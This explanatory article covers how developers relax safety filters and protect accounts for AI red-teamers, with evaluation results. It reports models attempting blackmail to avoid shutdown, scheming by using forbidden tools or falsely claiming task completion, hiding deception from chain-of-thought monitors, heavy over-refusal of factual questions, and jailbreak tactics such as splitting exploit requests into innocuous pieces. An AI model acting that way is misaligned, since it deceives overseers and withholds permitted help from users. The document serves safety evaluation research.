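# Relaxed Safety Filters and Account Protection for AI Red-Teamers

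## Why testers need the developer's cooperation

Red teaming an AI model means testing it as an adversary would, to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The developer, the company that builds and serves the model, does some of this with its own staff and invites outsiders to do more, while other outsiders test uninvited. The safeguards that stop criminals also stop all these testers, because someone checking whether a model will help make a weapon types much the same things as someone who wants the weapon. Developers therefore sometimes agree to switch off some safeguards for a tester for a set time, or promise not to close the accounts of people doing honest tests.

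Suppose a virologist wants to find out whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen more contagious. She opens an ordinary account and asks. The model declines. She rewords the question as a thesis problem, and the model starts to answer, but a filter cuts it off. After two days of trying variants, she finds that the developer has suspended her account. She now knows that the safeguards caught her particular attempts, but she still doesn't know whether the model could have given an amateur real help. That question matters even if the safeguards are good, because someone more patient may find a wording that gets through.

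A test from the summer of 2026 shows how much safeguards can hide. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, assessed what was then OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for the work. One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools DNA-synthesis companies use to check orders. The version OpenAI intended to launch refused outright. A second version, which did not tend to refuse, found a known way around a commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, though SecureBio adds that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. If SecureBio had been given only the launch version, it could have reported the refusal but could not have measured the model's ability to do the task.

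SecureBio calls the second version "railfree". The more common name is a helpful-only model, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. Developers make these models through post-training, the training that follows after a model has learned to predict text.

### The layers a request passes through

One layer of safeguards is the model's trained refusal, which the developer instills in post-training by teaching the model to decline harmful requests. The model usually has little to go on besides the text of the conversation, so it can't check whether a self-described virologist is one. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it, and that a system without that context will turn away some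 honest users and serve some dangerous ones. Because the refusal is trained into the model, a developer that wants to remove it for one tester generally has to serve that tester a different model.

Safety filters, or classifiers, are programs separate from the model, so the developer can switch them off without changing it. An input filter scans the request and an output filter scans the answer as the model produces it, and either can block what it scans. OpenAI applies its biology filters in the API (application programming interface), the connection through which customers' own programs send requests to the model.

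Recent systems separate input and output checks less neatly. The security company NeuralTrust, summarising OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, describes a fast classifier that flags anything about biology or hacking, followed by a slower reasoning model that decides whether the response violates the policy. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a further check decides whether to block it, which would explain an answer that stops halfway.

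Account enforcement works on a longer timescale. It consists of the monitoring, warnings, suspensions and bans that a developer applies to users who break its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the safety document for that model, describes automated systems that search across conversations for unsafe patterns no single moment would reveal. In biology, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, human reviewers work alongside the automated systems, and the company may suspend accounts, investigate users and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, counted 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. Most of these cases presumably had nothing to do with testing.

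Enforcement staff can use evidence the model lacks, such as where a user connects from and how they created the account. In September 2026, Anthropic described cutting off several scientists whose work with Claude could have helped develop biological weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* recounts that one of them had connected from an unsupported region through virtual machines in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Dustin Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate and shut it down anyway. A tester who imitates a careful attacker, with throwaway accounts and a cover story, leaves the same kind of evidence.

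Testers are bound by a contract as well as restricted by the technical layers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the usage policy, which sets out acceptable and unacceptable uses of the model, from the terms of service, the legal rules that bind every user. Breaching the policy also breaches the terms, and the developer can respond by closing the account or taking legal action. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to intentionally bypass its guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic". It gives jailbreaking as an example, which means wording prompts to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

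OpenAI likewise tells business customers in its services agreement not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and warns in its *Usage Policies* that users who circumvent safeguards can lose access. Read literally, clauses like these make much red teaming a breach of contract unless the developer has agreed to it. OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to many developers' models, similarly warns on its *Red Teaming* page that unapproved red teaming may lead to a ban by the developer or from the whole platform.

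When a request fails, an outside tester may not know whether a filter caught the input, the model abstained, or the interface cut the answer off, as Longpre and colleagues point out. The refusal rate an outsider measures therefore reflects the whole system, and it can change when the developer adjusts any part. Anthropic tells users that running into a real-time block does not by itself indicate a violation of its policy, but this is less reassuring for a tester who sends hundreds of such requests than for someone who asks one awkward question.

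### Relaxed safeguards and protection from bans

Testers ask developers for two concessions, relaxed safeguards and protection from bans. To relax safeguards, a developer removes or weakens one or more of them for a tester by switching off filters, serving a helpful-only model, or both. Protection from bans is a promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts of testers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed this promise in 2024 and call it a technical safe harbor, to distinguish it from a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue.

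The virologist would need relaxed filters, because with only a protected account she would still get refusals. A tester looking for jailbreaks needs the filters left on, since they are what is being tested, and needs the account to stay open through several hundred attempts that look like misuse.

SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol's capability with the biology filters off, then tested its safeguards after the limited release. The safeguard test used a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best performers refuse more than 90%. Those performers combine trained refusal with filters, so a refusal rate measured with GPT-5.6 Sol's filters off would not be comparable to theirs.

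Developers and intermediaries can protect a tester's account without relaxing safety filters, or relax filters without protecting the account. OpenRouter offers an approval under which it coordinates with developers to keep them from flagging the customer for policy violations. It also warns that some filters run while a request is still in memory, so they can flag a prompt even for customers with "zero data retention", where the provider stores nothing. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program each adjust safeguards in one field for successful applicants, but as Anthropic's policy describes them, neither includes a promise to leave the account alone.

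A tester working with the filters off produces the sort of text that account monitoring is meant to catch. If a developer relaxes its safeguards but forgets to tell its enforcement team, that team may ban a tester the developer has authorized.

### Where the practice comes from

Both concessions have precedents in computer security. Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Many also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what a tester may attack and how, what to report, and when to stop. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, which it defined as work that aims to find or fix a flaw, avoids harm to the public, and yields information used mainly to improve security. AI safety testers lacked comparable protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*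 mentions an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates complained about this.

The analogy with software is imperfect, though. A security researcher can often buy a copy of a program and attack it at home, but the leading closed models run on servers the developer controls, and everyone who uses them needs an account. Longpre and colleagues believe this gives AI developers more control over access than earlier technology companies had.

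Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download them, so a tester can retrain one to stop refusing requests without risking a ban. OpenAI did this kind of adversarial retraining on its own open model, gpt-oss, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. But it asked outside assessors to review its method rather than repeat the work, saying that few organisations beyond the major labs have the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

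The term "red team" also came from security, where it meant a group authorised to imitate an attack. Longpre and colleagues apply it to outsiders who may or may not have the developer's consent. OpenAI uses it more narrowly for stress-testing particular safeguards, and calls sessions in which specialists explore what a model can do "expert probing". The broad sense is more useful for questions of access, because both kinds of tester encounter the same filters.

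OpenAI began using outside testers with its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). For GPT-4, released in 2023, the company gave priority to testing the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity for autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. It also began supporting independent evaluations of early versions of GPT-4 before release, so outsiders could examine the model while OpenAI still had time to change it.

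### The occasions for testing

In a public contest, an organiser lets a crowd test one or more models, often for prizes, as at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. The contest rules authorise the testing, so participants who follow them have little reason to fear a ban.

A private engagement is a contract with chosen specialists, usually for pay and under a confidentiality agreement. The biosecurity expert David Relman tested a chatbot under such an agreement. The chatbot described how to release a modified pathogen in a public transit system and answered questions he had not thought to ask. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Relman would not name the product because of his agreement with its maker. The company later added some safeguards, but Relman thought them insufficient. Readers can't tell which chatbot it was or check whether the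 changes worked.

In pre-release evaluation, whole organisations test a model using their own methods. Relaxed safeguards suit this kind of testing best. For GPT-5, OpenAI let groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety test the model with and without safety mitigations. It also gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model to test with biological scenarios they devised themselves, and asked them to score how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

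Developers occasionally test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each company was both tester and tested, and had its own secrets to protect. Governments also test models, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by AISI of the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developer intends) and another by the private evaluator Apollo Research.

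The remaining case is independent research on a released model by people the developer did not invite. They use an ordinary account with all the safeguards on, and can do only what the terms of service allow. Their tests are realistic because, as Ahmad and colleagues note, only the released product fully represents the protections that users meet, including policy enforcement, which pre-release versions may lack. But that enforcement can also end their research. Longpre and colleagues cite researchers who lost their accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. A suspended researcher also loses access for any other work that depends on the same model.

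## Which safeguards are turned off, and what each setting measures

An uninvited tester with an ordinary account tests every layer of protection at once. To take an invented example, the same 300 attempts could give a very different result if the developer removed some of those layers.

Suppose a helpful-only model completes a harmful task in 40% of attempts. In the released product, trained refusal lets 10% of requests through, and the filters pass 5% of those. If each layer's pass rate doesn't depend on the other layers, the product completes the task in 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.002 of attempts, or 0.2%. A tester who makes 300 attempts then has about a 55% chance (0.998³⁰⁰) of seeing no successes.

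| Setting (all figures invented) | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full production system | 0.2% | 300 | 0.6 | about 55% |
| Full production system, account closed early | 0.2% | 20 | 0.04 | about 96% |
| Filters off, trained refusal intact | 4% | 300 | 12 | almost zero |
| Helpful-only model, filters off | 40% | 300 | 120 | practically zero |

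The tester of the full product will more likely than not report that the model never completed the task, even though the model completes it two times in five without safeguards. If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the tester will almost certainly find nothing. Safeguards can therefore hide a capability that matters again as soon as someone finds a better jailbreak or steals the model.

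Taking the 40% as the risk of the released product would be just as wrong, because it is 200 times too high. The developer can use the count of 120 successes to see how much its safeguards have to stop, but not whether they stop it. Even at 0.2%, attackers who made 10,000 attempts between them would succeed about 20 times, unless account enforcement caught them first.

### When the layers are not independent

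In real systems, the two layers are probably not independent. Trained refusal and filters both react to signs of a harmful purpose, so a wording that conceals the purpose may get past both. Suppose the filters pass half of the requests that trained refusal misses, instead of 5%. The deployed success rate rises to 2%, and 300 attempts produce six successes on average. A tester who measured each layer separately and multiplied the results would underestimate this rate by a factor of ten. Multiplying can also overestimate the rate, for example if the developer has trained its filters on the requests that the model fails to refuse.

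The model's success rate can also depend on the wording of the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Fable is public and has extra filters for biology and hacking, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests to try to get exploits (working attack code) for publicly documented software flaws. In ten sessions the testers made some progress by splitting the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the goal. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and in the other four a weaker model had to supply the decisive steps. Requests harmless enough to pass the safeguards also got less useful help from the model, so the 40% in the example would have been too high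 for them.

Attempts are also not independent of each other. The 55% figure assumes that every attempt has the same small chance of success. If one wording in 500 works every time, the average success rate is still 0.2%, but an attacker who finds or buys that wording will succeed on every attempt.

### The full production system

To test the full production system, the tester needs nothing from the developer except an account that stays open. The result shows what an attacker with the same account, skill and patience could have obtained at the time, but it may not hold later because safeguards can change. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of biology prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. Models' scores on these prompts changed from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers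 keep modifying their safeguards.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out that a test with the safeguards on gives only a lower bound on the harm an adversary might cause. Nobody can try every jailbreak, and people keep inventing new ones.

A production test also reveals little about the model behind the filters. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the bioinformatics company LatchBio, describes tests in which a filter blocked 40% of all tasks before the model could comply or refuse, and the model itself refused another 20%. LatchBio calls its estimates of the models' own judgement preliminary because the filter left so few decisions to observe.

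The production system sometimes includes more than one model. When the filters flag a request to Fable, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares outside tests of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators counted Opus 4.8's answers as its own, but significantly lower when they scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

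### Filters off, trained refusal intact

In this setting, the developer exempts the tester's requests from the filters but doesn't change the model. The tester learns how the trained model behaves without the filters. A success proves that the model has the capability being tested, but if the model refuses, the tester can't tell whether it has that capability.

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in this setting in April 2026. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the model refused nothing and scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also gave it ABLE, a series of nine tasks in which a model plans and performs a protein design with specialised biological software. But GPT-5.5 refused most of these tasks so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the rest.

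Evaluators often drop the attempts a model refused and score only the rest. This can mislead, because the questions a model answers may be easier than those it refuses. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on especially dangerous human pathogens, but on the few it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which answered nearly all of them.

In one ABLE task, the model said in every run that it could not help, yet some runs still earned credit. After declining, the model would propose a safer alternative that included much of what the original task had asked for. Counting refusal statements would therefore overstate how much help the model withheld.

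SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but drew no conclusion from this because only the GPT-5.4 figure included filters.

### Filters that record without blocking

The developer can also leave the filters running but have them log their verdicts instead of blocking anything. The tester sees the model's answer, and the log records whether the released product would have blocked it. In the invented example, one run of 300 attempts would yield the 12 successes expected with filters off and show which of them the filters would have caught. Since both results come from the same attempts, a tester could see whether the filters fail on the same requests as trained refusal.

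This setting can't measure how hard the filters are to evade, because testers are never blocked and so have no reason to reword a request and try again, as a blocked attacker would. In a long task, the model may also continue well past the point where the real product would have ended the session, producing steps that no user could have reached.

The same method works for account bans. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its protections are adequate, warns that constant bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more volatile. It proposes a main evaluation in which the developer bans nobody but tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score for how long they spent evading safeguards. A separate "ban evaluation" determines how much time to add.

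Testers have a reason to be careful, as a real attacker would, because any ban they would have received still counts against them. Some ways of getting around a ban are illegal to try, so the developer may have to rely on expert judgement to assess them.

### Helpful-only models

Developers usually turn the filters off when they serve a helpful-only model, which lets the tester estimate what the model could do for someone whom no safeguard stopped. This setting can't measure trained refusal, because the model has none. If the developer keeps the filters on, the tester can measure the filters by themselves. In the invented example, 2% of attempts would succeed with that combination.

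A helpful-only model differs from the released model in more than its refusals. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version in its biological tests of Mythos 5.1, on the tasks where refusals would have lowered the scores. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful tasks. Reviewers also found that it presented overoptimistic plans and guessed at yields and doses, and Anthropic thinks such faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. A low score could therefore reflect the special training as well as the model's limits.

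OpenAI had biology experts try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model for both GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the user's behalf. OpenAI wanted to use realistic workflows to test its existing estimate of "novice uplift", meaning how far the system could move a motivated novice towards competent execution. The experts scored the help a novice would get and noted where the model gave substantial help with particular steps and where it gave only less useful summaries. A model that refused halfway through would have been little use for this. OpenAI included the scores in its assessment for both launches and described the exercise in the system cards.

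This method's weakness is that an expert has to guess how a novice would fare. Experts ask better questions and notice mistakes. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. An expert's session may therefore go better than a novice's would, even if the expert tries to allow for the difference.

### Filter scores, rate limits and data retention

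Developers can also change what a tester can see, how often the tester can try, and what data the developer keeps, without altering the model's answers.

A tester with access to filter scores can see how strongly a request triggered a filter, not only whether it was blocked. If a small change in wording takes the score from far above the blocking threshold to just below it, the tester has found a weak spot to concentrate on. OpenAI and Anthropic have given such scores to the British and American government institutes. Ordinary attackers don't have these scores, so a jailbreak that took a tester a day to find might take them much longer.

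Raised rate limits let a tester send more requests per minute or per day, which matters most when successes are rare. If an attack had a hypothetical success rate of 0.2%, a tester would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. After 20 attempts with no successes, that upper bound is about 14%. But more requests don't help if the tester keeps sending the wrong ones, and an attacker may not have the same rate limits.

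OpenAI provides zero data retention to outside assessors who need it, which means it stores nothing from their tests. This protects test questions that would lose their value if they leaked into training data, and it avoids keeping hazardous material that neither party wants stored. The setting doesn't measure anything by itself. It also leaves enforcement staff with no stored conversations to search for suspicious patterns, so a test under zero data retention can't show whether that monitoring would have caught the tester.

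The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also matches testers' access to the purpose of the test. It suggests that people trying to break the safeguards should get documentation of the weaknesses the developer already knows about, so they don't waste effort rediscovering them.

### A taxonomy of access

Developers and testers have had no common vocabulary for these settings, so Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing, because more of one can't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a tester who knows everything about the training data may still miss a hidden behaviour that shows only in the model's internal activations.

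They divide access to the model itself into three depths:

- Black-box access allows the tester to send requests and read the answers. Helpful-only models belong here, as does the ability to switch filters on and off. So do early versions of the model and its written chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the machinery. The tester can see how the filters respond to each request, see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on data of the tester's choosing.
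- White-box access opens the rest, including all the internal activations and the gradients, which show how changes to the model's parameters would affect its output. The tester can also examine the filters separately from the model.

The taxonomy ranks access by how far testers can see into the system. It puts a helpful-only model at the shallowest depth because testers still only exchange text with it, even though the model could do more harm in the wrong hands than a table of word probabilities.

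Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with amounts of information into three cumulative access levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) consists of black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the outcome. Charnock and colleagues assume at least 20 business days of testing for all three levels.

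They link the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term exactly. In their reading, AL1 corresponds to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods, though they acknowledge that others could read the code differently. They think developers could offer AL2 today. AL3 is more speculative, since as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

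By this standard, Anthropic took a step backwards in September 2026, when it said that it was tightening security for external testing and that outside evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers on. Even AL1 includes the ability to turn them off. Anthropic also says that some outside evaluators test versions without harmlessness training, so they may still get a helpful-only model, but with the classifiers on. If the rule has no exceptions, and flagged requests about hacking go to Opus 4.8 in tests as they do in most products, outside tests of the new model's hacking ability will mostly measure Opus 4.8.

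### Paired results in 2026 system cards

Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish results both with and without safeguards. Some 2026 system cards do this, at least in part. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has the most paired results, and the table gives Anthropic's figures.

| Test | With fewer safeguards | With more safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 245 of 250 attempts succeeded (98.0%), filters off | No separate score; "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks |
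| Running a simulated influence campaign | Helpful-only version scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios | Trained version refused |
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 94.67% without a system prompt | 99.53% with the consumer app's system prompt |
| Hidden instructions that hijack a coding agent | 9.26% of attacks succeeded | 2.05% with an extra check for such instructions |
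| The same, with a stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Hidden instructions that hijack a browsing agent | 2.64% | 0% with two extra checks |

"Fewer safeguards" covers several different settings. In the Firefox test, Anthropic used the finished model, including its refusal training, and switched off only the surrounding filters. In the influence test, it removed most of the refusal training. The row on harmless responses compares results with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions a product gives the model before each conversation. With the system prompt, the share of harmful responses fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%. Neither figure includes the production filters.

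Anthropic didn't report scores with the filters on for Firefox or its other hacking evaluations. The filters fired consistently on all of them, so it concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8. That conclusion is reasonable for someone who asks openly, but Trajectory Labs' attempt to get around the filters is better evidence for someone who disguises the request. The 98.0% Firefox figure also comes from a simplified setup that lacks some of a real browser's defences.

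In the influence test, the helpful-only version ran a social media campaign over several simulated weeks, with obstacles such as account bans. One scenario aimed to suppress votes for a candidate and the other to inflame social divisions. The scores fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because the model was close to the maximum score and its targets were simulated people. The trained version refused both assignments, but they were openly malicious, so its refusals don't show how it would respond to a campaign presented as ordinary marketing.

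xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also gives figures for both sides, but from different tests. Before safeguards, Grok 4.20 scored 54% on the virology test that SecureBio used, against a human baseline of 22%, and solved 53% of a set of hacking challenges. xAI then gave the trained model several thousand prompts that broke its rules. The model complied with almost none of them, and with about 1% when a user added a jailbreak. On malicious tasks with several steps, it complied 30% of the time. As for the input filter, xAI says only that it refuses "almost all" direct requests about restricted chemistry and biology. Because the virology questions and the forbidden prompts are different, a reader can't work out how much of the measured capability the safeguards remove.

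Anthropic's figures on prompt injection also show why an average success rate can mislead. A prompt injection attack hides a command in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In the weaker coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 2.05% of attempts succeeded with the extra check on. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker should have broken about 39 of them, meaning it succeeded at least once in each. It broke 18, so the successes were concentrated in the more vulnerable scenarios. The check reduced the success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but it reduced the number of broken scenarios only from 31 to 18. The number of broken scenarios matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

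In the same test, one safeguard weakened another. About 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8, because the hacking filter had diverted the requests. Attacks on those responses succeeded 9.77% of the time, while none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Only 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model whose requests the filter never diverted. Anthropic attributes the gap between Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 almost entirely to the diversion. Comparing the diverted requests with those Fable 5.1 answered isn't quite fair, because the requests the filter diverted may have been the more dangerous ones.

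A similar effect appeared in Anthropic's tests of general behaviour. Fable 5.1, which diverts some requests to older models, scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. In the invented example, adding a layer can only lower the success rate, but in a system that passes blocked requests to another model, a filter meant to stop hackers can make the product easier to hijack. A tester who has the filters switched off won't see this effect.

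## What tests with relaxed safeguards have found

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The public could already use all six models. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

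OpenAI (2025) explains that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, but it doesn't list them. The companies tested the released models, which were still trained to refuse harmful requests, so any refusal in the results came from the model itself. In normal use, the relaxed safeguards might have stopped some harmful answers from reaching users. The companies wanted to see what kinds of harmful behaviour the models would attempt in difficult situations, not to estimate how often such behaviour happens in normal use.

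Anthropic automated much of its testing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, describes agents built on Claude that generated thousands of simulated conversations. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, with about 100 turns per investigation. Anthropic also built fictional scenarios by hand that gave a model the chance to do something harmful on its own initiative, such as blackmail someone or leak documents. Anthropic compared the results with those of its own models.

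The models differed most in their willingness to help with misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. The Claude models and o3 were much more resistant. o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most of Anthropic's measures, but it wrongly refused in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

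Every model attempted blackmail to stay in operation when a scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. All of them also showed some sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and some, most often Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, endorsed the delusions of simulated users who seemed paranoid. Anthropic nevertheless said it was not acutely worried that any of the models would commit serious sabotage or escape human control. It was somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

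OpenAI first tested whether models follow their developer's instructions when a user pushes against them. It hid a password in the system prompt and tried to extract it, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when users tried over several turns to talk them out of their instructions. But OpenAI was replaying conversations that its red-teamers had developed against OpenAI models, which probably gave Claude an advantage.

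To test jailbreaks, OpenAI reworded each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Its main score counted only the most harmful tenth of the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly the weakest, and the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading the answers, OpenAI's staff attributed most of the gap between the Claude models and the o-series models to mistakes by the automated grader. In one case, a landlord who despised old and disabled people asked how to deter such tenants without breaking the law. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and included a reminder of what the law requires, but the grader marked this as a failure.

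OpenAI also asked factual questions with web search turned off, to see whether the models would make up answers. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in these tests. On music and entertainment questions, Opus 4 refused 62% and got half of the rest right, so it answered about 19% of them all correctly. Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got a quarter of the rest right, or about 5% overall. o3 refused far less often. In a test about real people, it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones.

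The last group of tests measured scheming, which here means taking a forbidden action or lying about it afterwards. OpenAI used 13 simulated tasks it had designed with Apollo Research. In one, an agent promises not to use a restricted tool and then finds that the tool would get a much better result. In another, it can't complete a programming task but can claim that it has. OpenAI ran each task 100 times and averaged the scheming rates. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off. Overall, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardly differed.

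The models' written reasoning differed more. Before o3 lied, it typically wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to. Opus 4 often avoided mentioning lying even when it was deceiving, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought would have more trouble catching the deception.

Both companies listed reasons for caution, none of which were resolved by relaxing the filters. OpenAI had developed almost all the scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, and it adapted its tests very little for Claude. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, which may have biased the results. Most of Anthropic's tests also used a text format that OpenAI advises against for its API, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required the tester to write the opening words of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API doesn't let outside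 users do.

The relaxed safeguards probably mattered for only part of the exercise. Questions about musicians are unlikely to trigger a misuse filter, so OpenAI could have run its factual tests from an ordinary account. Filters would have interfered much more with Anthropic's requests about weapons and drugs.

OpenAI already knew some of what Anthropic found. Its own tests had shown that its reasoning models were the most robust, and the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched OpenAI's research priorities. OpenAI valued the unfamiliar scenarios more, such as those about whistleblowing. Anthropic made a similar argument for exchanging tests, saying in remarks quoted by VentureBeat that designing such scenarios involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all.

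### The dispute over OpenAI's access to Claude

Anthropic announced on 1 August, after the testing but before the results came out, that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5 before its launch. Anthropic called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that those terms forbid customers to reverse engineer the models or use them to develop competing products.

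OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI called this "industry standard" and said Anthropic's decision to restrict its access was disappointing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The joint testing had finished by then, and Anthropic's complaint concerned product development, not safety research. But the two are hard to separate, because the use Anthropic objected to included safety comparisons, and a company that learns where a rival's model fails can use that to improve its own. When the tester is a competitor, the developer has to judge which tests count as safety work, and the tester can lose access because of something its safety researchers had no part in.

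### Government tests of the safeguards

Both companies gave CAISI and AISI, which don't sell models, deeper access than they gave each other. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made testing agreements with both companies in 2024. Its parent agency, the US standards agency NIST, said at the time that the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. Both companies describe the arrangements as voluntary.

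*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave the two institutes. They tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses against jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The models they received ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected, and some were helpful-only versions, which let the institutes score how harmful an answer was. Anthropic also shared the filters' scores, the design of its safeguards, the weaknesses it already knew about, and the specific requests its policy prohibits.

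With this range of models, the institutes could find an attack that worked on an unprotected model, then move to better protected versions and adapt the attack whenever a new safeguard stopped it.

The institutes found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some of them individually. Another was a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. Anthropic decided a patch was not enough and restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. This is the strongest result in Anthropic's account because the testers had found a fault in the design, not just a gap in what the filters recognised. Anthropic doesn't report how long the discovery took or which of the shared materials it depended on.

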